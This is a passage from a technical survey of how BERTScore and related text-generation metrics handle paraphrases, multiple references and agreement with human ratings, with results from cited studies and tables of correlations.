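The result is stark but artificial. Machine translation may have damaged some of the paraphrases, although Kaster and colleagues inspected them and found them generally good. No competent translation system would write "a quick midfield at give-and-go". A random shuffle also doesn't always do much harm. One turned "lobster dive" into "dive lobster", which a reader would easily correct. Greedy matching doesn't check word order, so shuffling is close to its worst case.

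### Why BERTScore did well on scrambled sentences

Kaster and colleagues ran a second test on sentences originally in English and found a much weaker effect. The sentences came from PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a collection of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, each labelled by whether the two sentences mean the same. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" are a typical pair with different meanings. Kaster and colleagues picked the 100 cases in which the paraphrase shared the fewest words with the original. Even in these, the overlap was 0.84, against 0.94 for the near-copy with a different meaning. The metrics scored the two almost equally, with the paraphrase slightly higher on average. BERTScore and MoverScore gave the near-copy the higher score more often than the sentence-vector models did.

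The original BERTScore paper had already used PAWS as evidence in the metric's favour. Zhang and colleagues scored 667 sentences from PAWS and used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the scores separated paraphrases from non-paraphrases. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair outscores a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.685, while BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L all came in between 0.52 and 0.54. On ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, BERTScore reached 0.761 and BLEU 0.707, so scrambling reduced BLEU's result nearly to chance but lowered BERTScore's only a little.

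This is compatible with the failure on the 1,452 triples. In PAWS, both the paraphrases and the non-paraphrases keep the original's words, so they differ mainly in word order, which contextual embeddings capture better than n-gram counts do. In the triples with shuffled nouns, the correct sentence replaces half of the original's words while the wrong one keeps them all, and the penalty for wrong order is too small to make up that difference. PAWS is good evidence that rearranging the words of a sentence lowers its BERTScore, but not that BERTScore gives enough credit for new words, since its paraphrases contain so few of them.

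Even under conditions that favour it, BERTScore gets about three comparisons in ten wrong. A BERT classifier trained on PAWS-style examples reached 0.831, so a BERT model can learn to tell such sentences apart much better than BERTScore's matching does.

### Judging programs that write paraphrases

The problem is acute for paraphrase generators, whose output should keep the meaning of the input sentence but look different from it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, compared common metrics with human ratings of such outputs. On English sentences from Twitter, the BERT version of BERTScore had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings, METEOR 0.42 and ROUGE-L 0.25. BLEU's correlation was −0.12, so outputs with higher BLEU scores were, if anything, rated slightly lower.

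The candidates were then sorted into four equal groups by their edit distance from the reference, which measures how much one text must be changed to produce the other. The metrics agreed less with the human ratings as the distance grew, and agreement dropped sharply in the furthest group. The metrics are therefore least reliable for paraphrases whose wording differs most from the reference.

Shen and colleagues found that metrics often work better when a candidate is compared with the input sentence instead of the reference, since the candidate and the input should mean the same. With this change, BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.49 in English and from 0.33 to 0.40 on a Chinese dataset. The explanation is again distance in wording. The reference gave better results for candidates closer to it than to the input, and the input gave better results for the rest, which were the majority.

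They also managed to separate the influence of meaning from that of wording. First they selected pairs of candidates for the same input that had undergone about the same amount of rewording but differed in how well they kept the meaning. On the English pairs, differences in BERTScore had a correlation of 0.785 with differences in the human ratings. Then they selected pairs that were about equal in meaning, but in which at least one candidate had stayed close to the input's wording. Here the correlation was −0.42: people tended to rate the more reworded candidate higher, and BERTScore tended to rate it lower. This matches the PE2rr results. BERTScore tracks meaning well as long as the amount of rewording is held constant. (Shen and colleagues used another embedding model, SimCSE, to decide which candidates differed in meaning, so the 0.785 may come from cases that embeddings can separate easily.)

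Their remedy is a metric called ParaScore:

ParaScore = max(Sim(X, C), Sim(R, C)) + ω × D

X is the input, R the reference and C the candidate. Sim is BERTScore, and ω sets the weight of the second term. Because the formula takes the maximum, a candidate only needs to resemble either the input or the reference. D rewards new wording. It is −1 if the candidate copies the input, rises linearly to 0.35 as the edit distance from the input reaches 0.35, and stays there. Shen and colleagues capped it because further rewording had almost no relation to human ratings. As paraphrases of "NLP is a potential research field", "NLP is a promising research field" got a human rating of 0.4, while "NLP is a promising study area" and a still freer version both got 1.0.

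ParaScore raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.52 in English and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Chinese. Its lead was larger when Shen and colleagues added copies of the inputs as extra candidates with a rating of zero, but that test favors ParaScore, which rewards new wording, and they concede that the test isn't natural. The reward also makes little sense in translation or summarization, where new wording is acceptable but not a merit in itself. A doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), argues that any metric that rewards only matches with a few "gold" paraphrases may penalize correct alternatives. It proposes using a model to add more acceptable versions to the set.

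### Tests with machine-written paraphrases

Large language models have since made it practical to paraphrase whole test sets. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, did this to the benchmarks developers use to compare sentence embeddings. Nine of their English datasets consist of text pairs with human similarity ratings, and embedding models are usually tested on whether the cosine between the two embeddings ranks the pairs as the ratings do. Frank and Afli used the language model Gemma 3 to reword the texts, kept the original ratings and retested five embedding models. The average rank correlation fell by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, whereas it would have stayed the same if the embeddings depended only on meaning.

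The effect varied widely by dataset. There was a drop of 10.5 points on one dataset of short sentences but a slight gain on news texts averaging 461 words, perhaps because a few synonyms matter less in a long text. Larger models weren't more robust. The smallest of three Qwen3 embedding models lost 4.2 points, while the two larger ones lost 5.5 and 5.0.

Some of the loss may come from inexact paraphrases. A language model rated the English paraphrases 4.26 out of 5 for similarity to the originals, so not all of them kept the meaning exactly, and people checked only paraphrases in other languages. The test also contains no near-copies with errors, and it concerns vectors for whole texts, which BERTScore doesn't use. It does show that embeddings much newer than BERT are still sensitive to wording, though only mildly in this test.

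In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase the output of four systems that translate videos of German weather forecasts in sign language into text. They scored the original and paraphrased outputs against the unchanged references. BLEU fell by more than half for every system. For the best system, BLEU fell from 28.2 to 12.7 and ROUGE from 50.3 to 40.5. BLEURT rose for all four systems, by 0.007 to 0.053. The study did not test BERTScore.

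The LLM judges also mostly gave the paraphrases higher scores. Yazdani and colleagues used four language models as judges, and the judges' average quality score rose for every system, by 1.3 to 5.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Rewording a translation can't make it more faithful to the video, yet the ratings for adequacy, which is supposed to measure only whether the meaning is right, rose too, in one case from 3.04 to 3.30 out of 5. Either the smoother language influenced the adequacy ratings, or the judges favoured text written by another language model, which Yazdani and colleagues consider likely. In one of their examples, the reference says the weather will gradually calm down over the weekend, and the system predicted calm and fairly dry winter weather. The paraphrase changed a couple of words and kept the dryness, which the reference doesn't mention, but the judge's score rose from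 65 to 85. There were no human ratings to compare with, and weather forecasts are a narrow kind of text.

### Newer models and metrics in 2026

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) applies the original kind of test to recent language models and embedding models, using a sentence, a paraphrase and a wrong sentence that shares most of the first sentence's words. The embedding models were almost perfect when the wrong sentence changed a name or other entity. They had much more trouble when it changed only a described colour or size, or who did what to whom. Whether new embeddings have solved the problem therefore depends on the kind of error.

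BERTScore offers little protection against a text that merely uses the right words. Rizwan and colleagues also tested it on news articles with very short summaries. For each article, a language model wrote a text that was full of matching vocabulary but wasn't a summary. BERTScore gave this text at least as high a score as the human summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, did so in 20%. The human summary was a candidate in this test, not the reference, so the 64% can't be compared directly with the pass rates from translation.

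*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) includes the strongest trained metrics for translation and reverses the experiment by putting the errors into the reference and keeping the candidate fixed. A metric fails if it scores the candidate higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one. When the error was an added or removed negation, BERTScore failed in 5% of cases, xCOMET in 7% and MetricX-24 in 4%. BERTScore can therefore detect changes in negation, and on this test it does so about as well as metrics trained on human ratings.

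The scores changed much more for typing errors than for reversed meaning. Reversing the statement lowered BERTScore by 0.011 on average, while scrambling letters to create typing errors, which leaves the meaning intact, lowered it by 0.094. The scrambling was heavy, affecting between 30% and 90% of the reference. The trained metrics showed the same imbalance, with MetricX-24 changing by 1.16 points for reversed meaning and 8.10 for typing errors, and xCOMET by 0.073 and 0.326. A negation error changes the scores enough to distinguish two otherwise identical texts, but moderate differences in wording could easily outweigh it.

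Kim and colleagues put the most emphasis on another finding, that swapping a person's name or a similar entity in the reference caused every metric to fail on some items. The failure rate was 95% for BERTScore, 27% for xCOMET and 23% for MetricX-24. The BERTScore figure is hard to interpret. A wrong name ought to make the reference less similar to the candidate, yet the score of chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters, rose by 43 points on average. Swapping a few names can't do that on its own, so something else must have differed between the clean and damaged versions of these items. Until someone explains that difference, the 95% shouldn't be used to estimate how often BERTScore fails on ordinary mistakes in names.

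The *REBEAL* items resemble the easier half of the PE2rr experiment, in which the wording was nearly constant and BERTScore passed almost every time. None of them compares a reworded correct text with a near-copy that contains errors.

### From constructed sentences to ordinary outputs

The failure rate on constructed triples is a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary use, because researchers build the triples so that the text closer in meaning to the original is further from it in wording. In ordinary outputs, errors in meaning often come with errors in wording. A translation that gets the facts wrong, for example, tends to get more of the words wrong too. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tests whether embeddings can match people's statements by opinion, using both constructed and real statements. For 875 hard triples, GPT-4o rewrote each statement twice, once with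 the same opinion in different vocabulary and once with the opposite opinion in the same vocabulary. Three embedding models put the opposite opinion closer to the original 70% to 95% of the time. On triples of statements that people had actually made, the same models were right 58% to 60% of the time, which is still poor but much better than their results on the hard triples.

BERTScore's overall accuracy in practice depends on how often it has to compare a reworded correct text with a near-copy that contains an error. Suppose that it ranks 47% of those pairs correctly, and 98% of pairs whose wording is equally far from the reference, roughly as in PE2rr. If one comparison in ten pits a rewording against a near-copy, it ranks 93% of all pairs correctly. If half do, it ranks about 72% correctly. A constructed test can't show how common these comparisons are in practice, because its designers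 chose the proportion.

Researchers also choose which errors to test. Random shuffles and inserted negations are easy to produce in bulk and leave no doubt about which sentence is wrong. But a system that summarizes medical studies is more likely to overstate a weak effect or fail to mention the patients to whom it doesn't apply. *MedMeta* (2026) comes closer to realistic errors by scoring conclusions that language models wrote. Six model set-ups drew conclusions from medical studies, once from the true evidence and once from evidence whose findings had been negated. If BERTScore were sensitive to the difference, the conclusions from negated evidence should have scored clearly lower. In five of the six set-ups, their average score was as high as that of the conclusions from true evidence or slightly higher, and no gap exceeded 0.01.

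Those scores are averages over conclusions that differ in wording in many ways, so they don't show how often a particular false conclusion scored higher than a particular true one. All of them lie between 0.835 and 0.855. If they are raw scores from the default English model, they are barely above the 0.83 that unrelated sentences score, and the metric measured little similarity in either batch.

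How often a near-copy with an error outscores a correct answer also depends on how much correct answers usually differ from the reference, which varies between datasets. Two correct translations scored 0.815 against each other in TQ-AutoTest and 0.587 in PE2rr, although both datasets contain German sentences translated into English.

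## Studies with several references: how much correct answers differ, and how scores are pooled

The scores of 0.815 and 0.587 come from sentences with only two correct versions each. Datasets with five, ten or even fifty human texts per input show more fully how much correct answers differ. Researchers can also use them to test whether collecting more references reduces the paraphrase problem, since one of the references may resemble the paraphrase. More references do help, but how much depends on why the references differ.

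### The same content in other words, or different content

Two people who caption the same photograph may describe the same thing in different words, or they may describe different things. *Improving Image Captioning Evaluation by Considering Inter References Variance* (Yi, Deng and Hu, 2020) calls the first case "different descriptions" and the second "different concerns". Both occur in an example from *Towards Understanding Sample Variance in Visually Grounded Language Generation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2020). One caption mentions only a man in a yellow shirt running in a race. Another describes a runner in yellow with a convoy of motorcycles behind him and bystanders watching. A metric that recognized every synonym could match "man in a yellow shirt" with "runner in yellow", but it could not match the motorcycles with anything in the first caption.

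Translators have to convey everything in the source sentence, so their versions differ mainly in wording. Summaries and captions also differ in content, because their writers choose what to leave out. BERTScore can stay high when the wording differs, but different content lowers it even when that content is correct.

Zhu and colleagues used leave-one-out scoring to measure how much human texts differ. For each image or video, they took five human texts, scored each against the other four, and averaged the five results. They did this for seven datasets, using rescaled BERTScore among other metrics.

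| Task | Datasets | Average score of one human text against four others |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | Flickr8k, Flickr30k, COCO, PASCAL-50S | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| Video captions | VATEX in English and Chinese | 0.49 and 0.50 |
| Stories about pictures | VIST | 0.15 |

Random sentence pairs average 0 on this scale, so a person who writes a good story scores only a little above unrelated text. A system that scores 0.15 on VIST might write as well as people do, or its text might be barely relevant.

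### Why ten references may cover very little

Suppose an input has 1,000 correct outputs, all equally likely, and the test set contains ten of them as references. A perfect system that picks one of the 1,000 at random then has a 1% chance of exactly matching a reference. In practice, some wordings are far more common than others, which makes the first few references more useful and the later ones less so.

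Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, estimated the real distribution of corrections for language learners' sentences. They had crowd workers write many corrections of 52 short sentences, changing only what was necessary, and used a statistical method to estimate how many more corrections people would have come up with. The average was 1,351 per sentence.

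| Corrections that a random person would write with a probability of at least | Average number per sentence | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| 1% | 8.72 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 74.34 | 75% |
| any | 1,351 | 100% |

A handful of references therefore covers the popular corrections, and after that each new one adds very little. A perfect system that corrected sentences just as people do would match at least one of 20 references only about half the time, and a 21st would add about 0.4 percentage points. The figure of 1,351 is an extrapolation and includes some mistakes, since other workers accepted only 78% of the rarest corrections. But the combined probability of the rare corrections limits the perfect system's match rate much more than their exact number does.

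BERTScore gives partial credit for near matches, but it still marks down some correct answers more than others, and this can skew how systems behave. Choshen and Abend illustrate this with a short calculation. Suppose a system is 70% sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of finding a valid correction, while the references cover 40% of the valid corrections. If it corrects the phrase, its chance of getting credit is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it leaves the phrase alone, its chance is 0.30, the probability that nothing was wrong. Developers who tune the system for the score will train it to leave the phrase alone, though correcting it would be right twice as often. The effect is weak for errors with only one or two possible corrections, such as a missing plural, and strong for a badly chosen verb, which may have dozens of good replacements.

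Existing systems did make too few corrections. The human correctors changed six words in 36 of the test sentences, while no system did so in more than five. Two of the systems still scored higher than a perfect system would have with the same two references per sentence. Choshen and Abend conclude that dividing a system's score by the typical human score, as other researchers had proposed, doesn't remove the bias. They also took one system's 100 best outputs for each sentence and picked the one with the highest score. The more references they used, the more words the chosen outputs changed. This suggests that low coverage is part of the reason systems correct too little, although Choshen and Abend didn't retrain any system. They estimated even more valid answers for text simplification, about 2,636 per sentence.

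### Maximum, mean or merged references

BERTScore compares a candidate with one reference at a time, so researchers who use several references must choose how to combine the scores. If a candidate scores 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55 against three references, the maximum is 0.95 and the mean is 0.70.

Taking the maximum score across references makes sense if each reference is a complete answer, because a candidate then needs to resemble only one of them. The standard BERTScore software and *ROUGE* both do this. The other references then have no effect, even if they contradict the candidate, and a candidate can score high by sharing a fault with one reference. Taking the mean makes sense if a good answer should resemble the references as a group, perhaps because any one of them may be oddly or carelessly written. But the mean lowers a candidate's score for using one good wording instead of another,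 and even an exact copy of one reference scores below 1 unless all the references are identical. A third option is to merge the references into a single text before scoring, which assumes that they mention different things and that a good answer may draw on any of them.

Taking either the maximum or the mean over references can raise the low score of the paraphrase in the council example, "On Monday, councillors voted the plan down", if the added references share more of its words. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores after two more translators have added references.

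| Reference | Paraphrase (correct) | Near-copy (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| The city council rejected the plan on Monday | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| On Monday the councillors voted against the plan | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Councillors voted the plan down on Monday | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.68 |

With only the first two references, the near-copy would still score higher than the paraphrase under both the maximum (0.88 to 0.80) and the mean (0.75 to 0.67). Under the maximum, adding references never lowers the near-copy's score, so the paraphrase can overtake it only if a new reference uses nearly the same words as the paraphrase. Under the mean, the reworded references also lower the near-copy's score.

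In translation, taking the mean score across references and taking the maximum seem to work about equally well when people have written the references. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, used four human translations of the same English news sentences into Czech. Averaged over six metrics, which did not include BERTScore, the segment-level correlation with human ratings was 0.154 with the best single reference, 0.166 with the mean of all four and 0.165 with the maximum. When they added versions that other people had edited, the correlation rose until there were about seven references, then hardly rose further.

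### A fair comparison between systems and people

When a text's score is the highest it gets against any reference, an extra reference can raise the score but never lower it, so a score from ten references isn't comparable with a score from two. The same problem arises when researchers compare systems with people. If a test set has four human-written references per input, each one can be scored against only the other three, since it would get a perfect score against itself. A system scored against all four would have an advantage.

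Lin solved this in *ROUGE* by applying leave-one-out scoring to the systems too. With four references, the program scores each system summary against every set of three and averages the results. Suppose a summary scores 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 against the four references. Its ordinary score is the highest of these, 0.70. Its leave-one-out score is 0.675, the average of 0.70 in three rounds and 0.60 in the round that omits its best match. *SacreROUGE* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020), a software library for summarization metrics, adds a suffix to the name of any score computed this way so that nobody compares it with an ordinary one.

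### How a merged reference works

Yi and colleagues built a version of BERTScore for image captions that merges the references. It first sets every best match at or below a similarity threshold to zero, a step standard BERTScore lacks. The threshold is 0.4 for the base version of BERT and 0.83 for RoBERTa-large. For RoBERTa-large, this is almost exactly the average score of unrelated sentences.

Once the threshold is set, the program merges the captions. It picks one at random as the base, then goes through the others in turn and adds to the base the vectors of any tokens that have no match there. If the base is the caption about the man in the yellow shirt, the program would probably add the motorcycles and bystanders but not "runner". The result isn't a grammatical sentence, but that does little harm because each vector already contains information about its original context.

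The program then calculates the candidate's recall against the merged reference, with idf weights. It leaves unmatched tokens out of the average, so omitting the motorcycles doesn't lower the candidate's recall at this step. With this recall alone, a caption could score well by matching a single word. The program therefore removes stop words (very common words such as "a" and "on") and computes recall again, this time without idf weights and with unmatched words counting as zero. The final score is the product of the two recalls.

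Yi and colleagues removed stop words because "a bird standing on the blue handrail" and "a bird flying on the blue sky" share five words but describe different scenes. Idf weighting doesn't solve this problem because it gives low weights to words that are common in captions, such as "man", "dog" and "girl", even though a mistake in one of them changes the meaning of the whole caption.

Yi and colleagues tested the new metric on 12 teams from a 2015 captioning competition that used COCO, a large collection of photographs with five human captions each. Human judges had assessed what share of each team's captions were at least as good as a person's. The Pearson correlation with these shares was 0.873 for ordinary BERTScore and 0.932 for the new metric. They also added the steps one at a time, using BERT-base. The threshold raised the correlation from 0.807 to 0.822, merging gave the largest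 gain, raising it to 0.867, and removing stop words raised it to 0.875.

With only 12 teams, a correlation of 0.873 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.96, although the comparison between the two metrics is somewhat more precise because both scored the same teams. The results for single captions rest on far more data: on 5,664 examples from Flickr8k, Kendall's correlation with expert ratings rose from 0.367 to 0.451 with RoBERTa-large and from 0.393 to 0.481 with BERT-base. Yi and colleagues also tried a version without embeddings, which matches only identical words but still merges the references and drops stop words, and it reached 0.471. For these captions, careful handling of the references and stop words improved the correlation more than recognizing synonyms did.

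Both of the metric's factors measure recall, so it barely penalizes a caption that covers the merged reference but also mentions an elephant that isn't in the image.

### How much a ranking depends on who wrote the references

*References Matter*, by Casola and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on summaries. SummEval, one of its datasets, has 100 news articles with 11 human summaries each. GUMSum has 48 texts from 12 genres, with five summaries each. DUC2004 has 489 news articles, most with four summaries of at most 75 characters. Casola and colleagues scored the outputs of four large language models on all three datasets, and on SummEval they also scored 16 systems from 2017 to 2019.

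Human summaries score poorly against one another. The average leave-one-out score on ROUGE-L was 28.5 out of 100 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004. It also matters a great deal which person's summary one scores. For a typical SummEval article, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores among the human summaries were about 35 points apart. The systems' outputs for the same article spanned less than 20 points, and those of the four language models much less. (These ranges are only roughly comparable. The systems faced a different set of references, and a range over four texts tends to be narrower than one over eleven.)

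To test whether such differences affect rankings, Casola and colleagues drew one reference at random for each document, ranked the systems by their average scores, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average Kendall correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the choice of references never changed the order.

| | SummEval | GUMSum | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
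| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

Casola and colleagues conclude that metrics that focus more on meaning give more stable rankings than metrics that count words. This holds for BERTScore only on SummEval. On GUMSum, its rankings were nearly unrelated from one draw of references to the next, and on DUC2004 they were the least stable of any metric in the table.

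The likely reason is that BERTScore barely separated the language models. With all five GUMSum references, their average scores were 90.17, 90.23, 90.33 and 90.40 out of 100, so a slightly different set of references could easily reorder them. On DUC2004, two models scored about 91.2 and the other two about 89.9. If the choice of references randomly changed the order within each pair but never mixed the pairs, the average correlation would be 0.67, close to the 0.71 observed. On SummEval, BERTScore's stability also fell from 0.79 to 0.62 when Casola and colleagues ranked only the four language models. BERTScore is fairly stable when systems differ a lot, as the older ones did, but unstable when they are close, which is when people most want to use a metric to choose between them.

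Rankings generally became more stable with more references. On SummEval, when scores were pooled by taking the maximum, ROUGE needed five to ten references to match the stability of BERTScore with one. When scores were averaged instead, ROUGE-L became more stable than BERTScore after three references. Some of this improvement is inevitable because the references are drawn from a fixed pool. Any two draws of four from GUMSum's five summaries must share at least three, and with all five there is only one possible ranking.

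A stable ranking can still be wrong. For example, ranking systems by the average length of their summaries would give the same order with any set of references. Casola and colleagues therefore also compared the metrics with human ratings of single summaries, and found at best weak correlations on both SummEval and GUMSum. On SummEval, the correlation rose steadily as they added references. BERTScore did best on coherence, fluency and relevance, while METEOR and the mean version of ROUGE did better on consistency with the article. On GUMSum, adding references made no difference or slightly lowered the correlation.

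More references didn't help on GUMSum, perhaps because the students rated nearly everything highly, which left little variation for a metric to predict, and because they often preferred the machine's version.

| Author of the summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
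| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |

With nine summaries per document, each would be the favourite 11% of the time by chance, and the human summaries were the favourite slightly less often than that. If a candidate is at least as good as the references, its distance from them is a poor measure of its quality, and adding more references of the same standard won't change this.

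Some references are worse than these. Oliva and colleagues list the quality of human-written references among the threats to the validity of metric tests. In SummEval, one of the 11 reference summaries for each article is the set of highlights that the news website published with it. Earlier researchers had criticized these highlights for containing extraneous facts and mentions of other articles, yet many papers use them as their only reference. When Casola and colleagues compared the highlights with the ten summaries that people had written for the dataset, the highlights scored below almost every system's output on the word-counting metrics and about level with the language models' output on BERTScore.

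### Freer references written by people

References written by different people can also share a bias. Translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the source sentence, a style known as translationese, so a second ordinary translation adds little variety. A system that writes more natural sentences then scores lower against both references.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tried to remove this bias from the references. They asked linguists to paraphrase existing German translations of English news as much as possible without changing the meaning, using many synonyms and a different sentence structure and starting point. An earlier trial without the words "as much as possible" in the instructions had produced only minor changes. Kaster and colleagues later used such paraphrases for their triples with shuffled nouns.

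BLEU scores fell sharply, from 43.6 to 15.1 for the system that people rated highest, but the rankings improved. Over 22 systems, BLEU's Kendall correlation with human ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.79, and BERTScore's from 0.78 to 0.82. Those systems form 231 pairs, so BLEU ordered about eight more pairs the way people did, and BERTScore about five more. The gains were larger on the previous year's test set, where BLEU's correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.91 and BERTScore's from 0.80 to 0.90.

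The matching phrases help to explain the improvement. With the ordinary reference, the top-rated system's most frequent four-token match was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. With the paraphrased reference, its most frequent matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". A system can match phrases like "he said" by following the English sentence closely, even if it gets the facts wrong.

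Freitag and colleagues then compared three versions of a translation system, two of which used techniques that make the German more natural. Human raters gave the plain version 84.5 points out of 100 and the other two 86.1 and 87.8. BLEU with the ordinary reference scored the plain version highest, at 39.4 against 34.6 and 37.9. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked the three versions in the same order as the raters, though by tiny margins (12.5, 12.7 and 12.9).

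Pooling more references didn't achieve this. BLEU scored against two translations and two sets of paraphrases together reached a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.79 for one set of paraphrases alone. Most of the phrases that matched a paraphrase also matched an ordinary translation, so pooling brought the stock phrases back and the paraphrases hardly affected the result.

BERTScore did as well with carefully selected references as with paraphrased ones. Freitag and colleagues had raters judge the accuracy of the two ordinary translations of each sentence and kept the better one. With these references, BERTScore's correlation was also 0.82. The 2019 results therefore don't show that BERTScore needs paraphrased references.

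Zouhar and Bojar's results seem to conflict with those of Freitag and colleagues. Their most expensive translations, by academics who specialize in translation, made slightly worse references than those of a good commercial agency, with an average correlation of 0.147 against 0.154. They suspect that the academics restructured the sentences too freely for the metrics to match them. Both results may be right, because Zouhar and Bojar studied single sentences, while Freitag and colleagues studied whole systems. A freely worded reference resembles no candidate very closely, which makes the scores for single sentences noisier. Much of that noise averages out over a whole test set, so the fact that free references reduce the bias against natural-sounding systems matters more there.

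### References written by language models

In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to reword the reference because linguists are expensive. They wrote ten instructions, such as changing the sentence structure or making the language more formal, and generated one new reference with each. Then they scored translations against all eleven references. The table shows BERTScore's segment-level Kendall correlation with expert ratings.

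| | One reference | Eleven, maximum | Eleven, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| English to German | 0.232 | 0.259 | 0.200 |
| English to Russian | 0.192 | 0.235 | 0.194 |

Taking the maximum score helped in all three cases, while taking the mean made the results for German worse. Unlike human translations, some of these references were produced by instructions to change the tense or tone, so a good translation should not resemble them. Bad rewordings rarely affect the maximum. When Tang and colleagues removed those that GPT-3.5 judged to have a different meaning, the correlations hardly changed. For ranking whole systems with BERTScore, however, the mean did slightly better. It put 83.2% of system pairs in the right order, against 82.1% with the maximum and 77.4% with one reference.

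The gains are useful but limited. Even with eleven references, BERTScore had a lower segment-level correlation than COMET with one reference in all three language pairs. Each additional reference also helped embedding-based and trained metrics less, and Tang and colleagues suggest that using more than 20 may not be worthwhile.

Rewording a reference can't add content that its author left out. If a person summarizes an article about a new bridge without mentioning the cost, ten faithful rewordings won't mention it either, and a system's summary that does will lose points against all eleven references. Rewording references therefore suits translation better than summarization, although Tang and colleagues also report improvements on SummEval.

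Casola and colleagues object that language models write less varied text than people do. In their data, summaries by four different models were much more alike than summaries by different people, especially in meaning and grammar. The difference may be smaller for rewordings, because Casola and colleagues compared independent summaries, whereas Tang and colleagues explicitly asked for variety. When the candidates also come from language models, they may share the references' style and score higher than they deserve, much as translationese does with ordinary references. Tang and colleagues' results can't show whether this happens, because their candidates were translations from a 2022 competition and summaries by the older SummEval systems.

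### What to report

A score based on several references is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the pooling rule and the number of references per input. Papers that compare systems with people should also report whether both were scored against the same number of references.

The spread of scores across reference sets is just as important, but researchers rarely report it. Zhu and colleagues found that 58 of 60 papers on generating text from images or video gave no variance for their results. When a test set has several references, researchers can easily calculate the spread by drawing a fixed number of them at random for each input, scoring every system against the same draw, and repeating this 20 times or more. They can then report the mean and standard deviation of each system's score. It also helps to report how often one system beats another across the draws, since a draw that lowers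 one score may lower the other too. If the order keeps changing, as it did for the language models on GUMSum, the scores don't show which system is better. When Zhu and colleagues repeated such draws for captions, the standard deviation shrank as they used more references.

Researchers can't measure this spread with only one reference per input. They can collect more references for part of the test set, which may be a better use of money than adding inputs. Zouhar and Bojar cite an earlier study in which BLEU was about as reliable with 100 to 200 sentences and six or seven references each as with 3,000 sentences and one reference each.

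For some kinds of text, even several references are unlikely to be enough. Reviewers of the same scientific paper often pick out different weaknesses, and a new review can raise a valid point that none of them made. *One Reference or Many* (2026), which compares ways of training models on such reviews, notes that BERTScore often works poorly on open-ended text. In that study, 30 machine-learning researchers ranked the generated reviews of 50 papers, with three people reading each set.

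## Correlation studies: how closely the scores follow human ratings

Researchers usually collect human ratings once, check how closely a metric's scores follow them, and then use the metric alone. Much of BERTScore's reputation comes from such checks. It did very well in most of them, but some of the correlations depend heavily on which systems were compared.

### BERTScore's results on the 2018 translations

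Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on 149 systems from the 2018 WMT conference, in 14 translation directions. They had chosen the embedding layer using 2016 data, so the 2018 data were a fair test. The table gives the results for translation into English, with Pearson correlations for whole systems and Kendall correlations for single sentences.

| From | Systems | System level: BLEU | System level: BERTScore | Segment level: BLEU | Segment level: BERTScore |
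|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 5 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| German | 16 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Estonian | 14 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.285 | 0.397 |
| Finnish | 9 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| Turkish | 5 | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.292 |
| Chinese | 14 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.178 | 0.264 |

BERTScore matched human ratings more closely than BLEU in 13 of 14 translation directions at the system level and in all 14 at the segment level, counting seven directions into English and seven out of it. The segment-level result is stronger evidence because BLEU's system-level correlations were mostly too high to leave much room for improvement, and each was based on only 5 to 16 systems. The segment-level correlations for translation into English were based on 5,000 to 78,000 sentence pairs. At the segment level, BERTScore also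 outperformed RUSE, a metric trained on human ratings from earlier years, in all seven directions into English.

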